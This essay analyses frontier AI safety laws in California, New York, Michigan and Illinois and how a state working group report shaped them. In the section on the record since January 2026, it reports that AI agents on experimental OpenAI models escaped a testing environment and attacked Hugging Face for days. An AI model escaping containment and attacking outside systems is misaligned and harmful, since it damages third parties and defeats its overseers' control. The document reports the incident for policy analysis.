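Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Whether a developer has the lighter duties depends on compute alone, which goes against the working group's advice. The state could defend this as the kind of first filter that the group accepted.

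The law uses compute and revenue together, rather than compute alone, to decide which companies face the heavier duties. But revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its model is dangerous. The measures the working group found promising for safety policy were tests of a model's capabilities and evidence of its effects in use. It conceded that both have practical problems, since nobody has settled which tests to trust.

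Adding a compute test addresses one of the working group's two complaints about company-size measures. A huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI will not have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the law does not apply to it. The other complaint was that these measures miss influential models from small firms such as DeepSeek, and the compute test makes that problem worse. A firm now escapes the main duties if it falls below either threshold, and the working group cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that good models need less compute than they used to.

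The trade groups quoted this part of the report to oppose the revenue test and argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". When Diane Dixon, a Republican member, asked a similar question at the September hearing, Wiener said he didn't want to burden start-ups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI. The report's advice on protecting start-ups supports him. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that it might then need to pass another law.

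The result is defensible if the law's purpose is to spare small companies, but it does not address the working group's warning about company size. It would be easier to accept if officials could correct it quickly. The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, potentially using model capabilities, but the enacted law leaves every change to the legislature.

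### Rival sources

Much of SB 53 could have come from Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which had the same compute threshold, safety protocols, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The report may also have drawn on SB 1047, since MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft's principles resembled the vetoed bill.

Companies' own practice is an equally plausible source of SB 53's safety framework requirement. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The working group had drawn on the same frameworks, so their inclusion in the law is weak evidence of the report's influence.

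The European Union's influence is harder to see in the final text. Bennett listed the EU AI Act as an inspiration alongside SB 1047 and the report, particularly for the Act's flexible scope. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but lets regulators consider other measures such as the number of users. The July draft gave the Attorney General a power that resembled this arrangement, but the final text omits it.

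Most of the changes between July and September resulted from negotiation. Adam Billen of Encode said at the September hearing that the last amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Besides removing the audits and the contractors' protections, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. Other changes were stricter on industry. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold gained some duties, and the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 in the July draft to more than 50.

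Billen said these amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. He had a point about the changes affecting smaller developers, but not about those affecting contractors or the power to update thresholds.

The clearest sign of direct borrowing is minor and concerns how to judge a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues suggest considering how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three things, in the same order.

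The report probably affected the bill's chances of being signed more than its contents. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice. Without the working group, Wiener would probably still have proposed some kind of transparency law, but with less reason to expect Newsom to sign it. The report's effect on Newsom's decision is uncertain, though, because his administration helped negotiate the final text, and the September concessions may have mattered more to him.

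### The record since January 2026

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The group counts at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

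OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer May document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control. If the May document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company has to follow it and summarize the results when it releases a model, so assigning the tiers privately would not be enough.

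SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It still said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

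The July 2025 draft might well have covered the incident. It made losing control of a model reportable if that damaged property or financial interests, and a long attack on another company's systems probably did some damage of that kind. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under European law, although future ones may not be. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, though it had opposed the law.

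Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so SB 53 could matter to the case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

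Outsiders cannot easily judge how well incident reporting works, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and does not require the Office of Emergency Services to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027.

### Writing existing practice into law

Critics of transparency laws object that they mostly make companies' existing practices a legal duty, and SB 53's supporters largely concede that this is true of SB 53. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and each large developer writes its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure substitutes for real change.

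One argument for the law is that voluntary promises may not last. Anthropic argued that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, a missing assessment would have been a broken promise before 2026, but under the law it may now be an offense for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

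I find this reply convincing, but it depends on companies continuing to make specific promises. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The penalties may not offset that incentive, since the maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

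## New York's RAISE Act and bills in other states

New York legislators passed their own frontier AI bill before the California working group finished its report. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, on 5 March 2025, 13 days before the California draft appeared. The New York Senate passed it almost unanimously on 12 June, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The final California report came out five days later.

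The final report therefore can't have influenced the Act as passed. The March draft could have, because legislators amended the bill that spring, but at least one of their changes went against its advice. An early version, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, protected whistleblowers and required developers to hire an independent auditor. The version that passed had neither provision. Bommasani and colleagues still described the New York bill as including annual third-party audits, because they cited an earlier text. If their report influenced New York at all, it probably did so later, through California's SB 53.

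### The Act as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, applied to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. A model counted as frontier if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and its final training run alone cost more than $100 million.

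A cheaper model also counted if its developer had spent more than $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, meaning training it to reproduce the larger model's abilities. This partly addressed the working group's worry about powerful models that cost little to build. But a small firm that only distilled other companies' models would usually have been exempt, because it would not have spent $100 million in total.

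Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a written safety framework, which the Act called a "safety and security protocol," and publish it with limited redactions. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The Act's most demanding provision barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Deployment included a developer's internal use of the model, except for development and testing. The Act did not define "unreasonable," which would have left the attorney general and the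 courts to decide what level of risk was allowed.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Incidents included near misses, such as the theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

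### The governor's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it.

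The sponsors had tried to use SB 53 to get their own bill signed. On the day Newsom signed the California law, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that the RAISE Act did the same "simple, crucial thing." Hochul's proposal followed SB 53 more closely than they wanted. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the proposal a complete rewrite and reports that it led to a stalemate, which ended when legislative leaders persuaded her to accept a somewhat stronger version.

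Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators pass a chapter amendment, a later bill containing the agreed changes. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment replaced the original text with one that often copies SB 53 word for word (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). Most of the legislative findings are also the same. The table compares both versions with the California law.

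| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Compute and training cost | Compute and revenue over $500 million | Compute and revenue over $500 million |
| Bar on deploying dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Reportable incidents | Actual harm and many near misses | Four narrow kinds | The same four kinds |
| Normal reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
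| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Main recipient of reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| New whistleblower protections | None | None | Some employees |

The amendment also made the Act stricter in a few ways. It imposed some duties on frontier developers with less revenue and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50. Large developers must now send the state the same summaries of internal risks that California requires.

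The loss of the deployment bar matters most because it was the only provision that directly limited what a company could release. The narrower definition of an incident may also leave serious incidents unreported. California officials decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and New York has now adopted the same definition. The original wording fits that attack much better because it covered models acting on their own in ways that show an increased risk of critical harm.

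New York's new office partly makes up for this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, lets the office write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The California working group wanted the agency in charge of incident reporting to expand the system as it learned, and New York's law follows that advice more closely than California's does. Large developers must also register with the office every two years, disclose their major owners and share the cost of running it.

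The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch." That would probably take another law, because the Act's rulemaking section covers carrying out the existing duties and adding disclosures. In November the office opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

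The sponsors presented the result as a victory. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes, credits the Act with "nation-leading protections" won despite millions of dollars in industry lobbying. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many people saw the changes as a concession to the industry, and they expect few companies to lobby hard to abolish such rules. New York's law is stronger than California's on the reporting deadline and the new office, so the sponsors' claim is fair there, but companies no longer face a legal standard for how safe a model must be.

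### How the laws would treat one developer

Suppose a developer has $300 million in yearly revenue, has spent $150 million on training, and used 2×10²⁶ FLOP in its largest training run.

The developer's revenue does not matter under the RAISE Act as passed. The developer's largest training run, at 2×10²⁶ operations, exceeds the compute threshold, but the model counts as frontier only if that run alone cost more than $100 million. The Act priced computation at average published cloud rates, regardless of what the developer paid. The run passes $100 million if those rates are more than 50 cents per 10¹⁸ operations.

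The Act applies to a developer that spent $150 million on training if one run cost $120 million, but not if that run cost $90 million and the other $60 million went to smaller models. A developer covered by the Act must publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under the amended Act, the company is a frontier developer because of its compute, but not a large one, because its revenue is below $500 million. For each new model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It does not need to have a safety framework or register. The section on the attorney general's penalties names only large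 frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine even if this company fails to report an incident.

Michigan's 2025 bill uses spending on computation as its test, regardless of operations or revenue. It applies to a company that has developed a model using at least $5 million of computation and has, within the past 12 months, spent at least $100 million in total on computation to develop one or more models. If the example company did at least $100 million of its training in the past year, the bill would require more of it in some respects than either New York text, including a published audit every year. If the company spread the $150 million evenly over two years, the bill would not apply to it.

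Because of the revenue test, New York will know little about how this developer manages its risks, even though the developer's model exceeds the state's compute threshold.

### Michigan's bill and the first Illinois bill

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) a week after the California report came out. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety and security protocol and to report on their risk assessments at least every 90 days. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million.

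A third-party auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its protocol, and would have to identify in a published report any part of the protocol too unclear to judge. This requirement would help address the problem of vague frameworks under SB 53, though companies could still write vague protocols.

The bill's whistleblower protections cover contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks, as well as ordinary employees. They apply to reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law, an approach the California working group had suggested legislators consider. Enforcement would be weak, however, because an employee would have only 90 days to sue and would need clear and convincing evidence that she was about to make a protected report, and the civil fine for retaliation would be at most $500.

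The report probably had little influence on Lightner's bill, despite the timing. The bill closely resembles the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech introduced on 18 February, a month before the California draft. Both bills require the 90-day reports, the published protocol and the yearly audit by a "reputable third-party auditor." The Michigan provisions can't have come from SB 53 either, because Wiener did not add safety frameworks to that bill until 8 July.

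Didech's bill is the Illinois one that Bommasani and colleagues use as an example. It stalled when the House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 11 April 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). Michigan's bill got slightly further. LegiPlex (2025), a bill tracker, records that a committee approved it on 11 September and that it went to another stage of review a week later, but it has not become law. The free-market Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicted that the bill would drive AI development out of the state. The bill selects developers by what they spend, wherever they are based, which makes that objection weaker than it sounds.

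### The 2026 bills

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modeled in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The act uses California's $500 million revenue test and New York's 72-hour deadline, and adds whistleblower protections.

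The Illinois law's main innovation is an annual third-party audit of whether a large developer has complied. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. Didech's failed bill is a more natural precedent for the audit than the California report, which is an unlikely source because it didn't ask for compulsory audits. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act were not the source, since neither requires audits.

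Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Illinois cities cannot write their own rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled standards and the effect on open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. An alternative, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The idea of granting legal protection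 in exchange for transparency appears in neither the report nor SB 53.

The bill tracker track.mn lists a Minnesota bill, HF4532, whose terms match the RAISE Act as passed, including "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and a duty to keep records for five years after deployment ends. Unlike the RAISE Act, it would also let people harmed by AI sue. The bill appears to draw on New York's original text rather than on SB 53 or the report. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a Utah transparency bill that, by contrast, overlaps with SB 53.

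Legislators in the two states that acted first have also taken up audits. In May 2026 Gounardes proposed adding third-party verification of safety frameworks to the RAISE Act, but FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows no action on his bill after its referral to committee. California enacted two laws in September that set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said a California-specific system could add to regulatory fragmentation. Unlike the Illinois law, which requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, these laws regulate who may perform audits for compliance with state law.

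### Convergence or patchwork

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois added to "an emerging patchwork," but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework." Dougherty (2026) reports the legislators' estimate that those states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

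For frontier developers, the laws in California, New York and Illinois are better described as converging than as a patchwork. They share a basic design and much of their scope, and a company that follows the strictest version of a rule usually satisfies the others. For example, reporting an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Illinois's audit is an extra expense, but it doesn't stop a company from complying with the other two laws. The other differences mostly add routine work, such as registering in New York and sending similar reports to several agencies. Conflicting requirements would be much more damaging, but none of the three laws seems to require what another prohibits.

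Writing about California and New York in February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer similarly argued that the feared flood of conflicting frontier AI rules had not arrived. Singer had some stake in this conclusion because he was a lead writer of the California report, which had called for harmonization. The texts of the two laws support their conclusion, although the alignment was partly political. Phillips-Robins and Singer think Hochul probably chose California's approach because it was less likely to provoke the industry.

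The report contributed only indirectly to this convergence, because the other states worked from SB 53. New York copied much of SB 53's text, and Illinois built on the California and New York laws. The amended RAISE Act's operative provisions do not mention the report, and the working group had not specifically recommended the features that New York and Illinois added, such as a dedicated office and compulsory audits.

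California and New York could also enforce similar wording differently. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive. New York's office could interpret the shared definition of an incident more broadly than California has, or use its rulemaking power to ask for more information.

The laws could also diverge again if one state goes beyond requiring disclosure. In November 2026, Newsom's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopts binding standards for how safe a model must be, New York will have to decide whether to adopt the kind of rule that Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.
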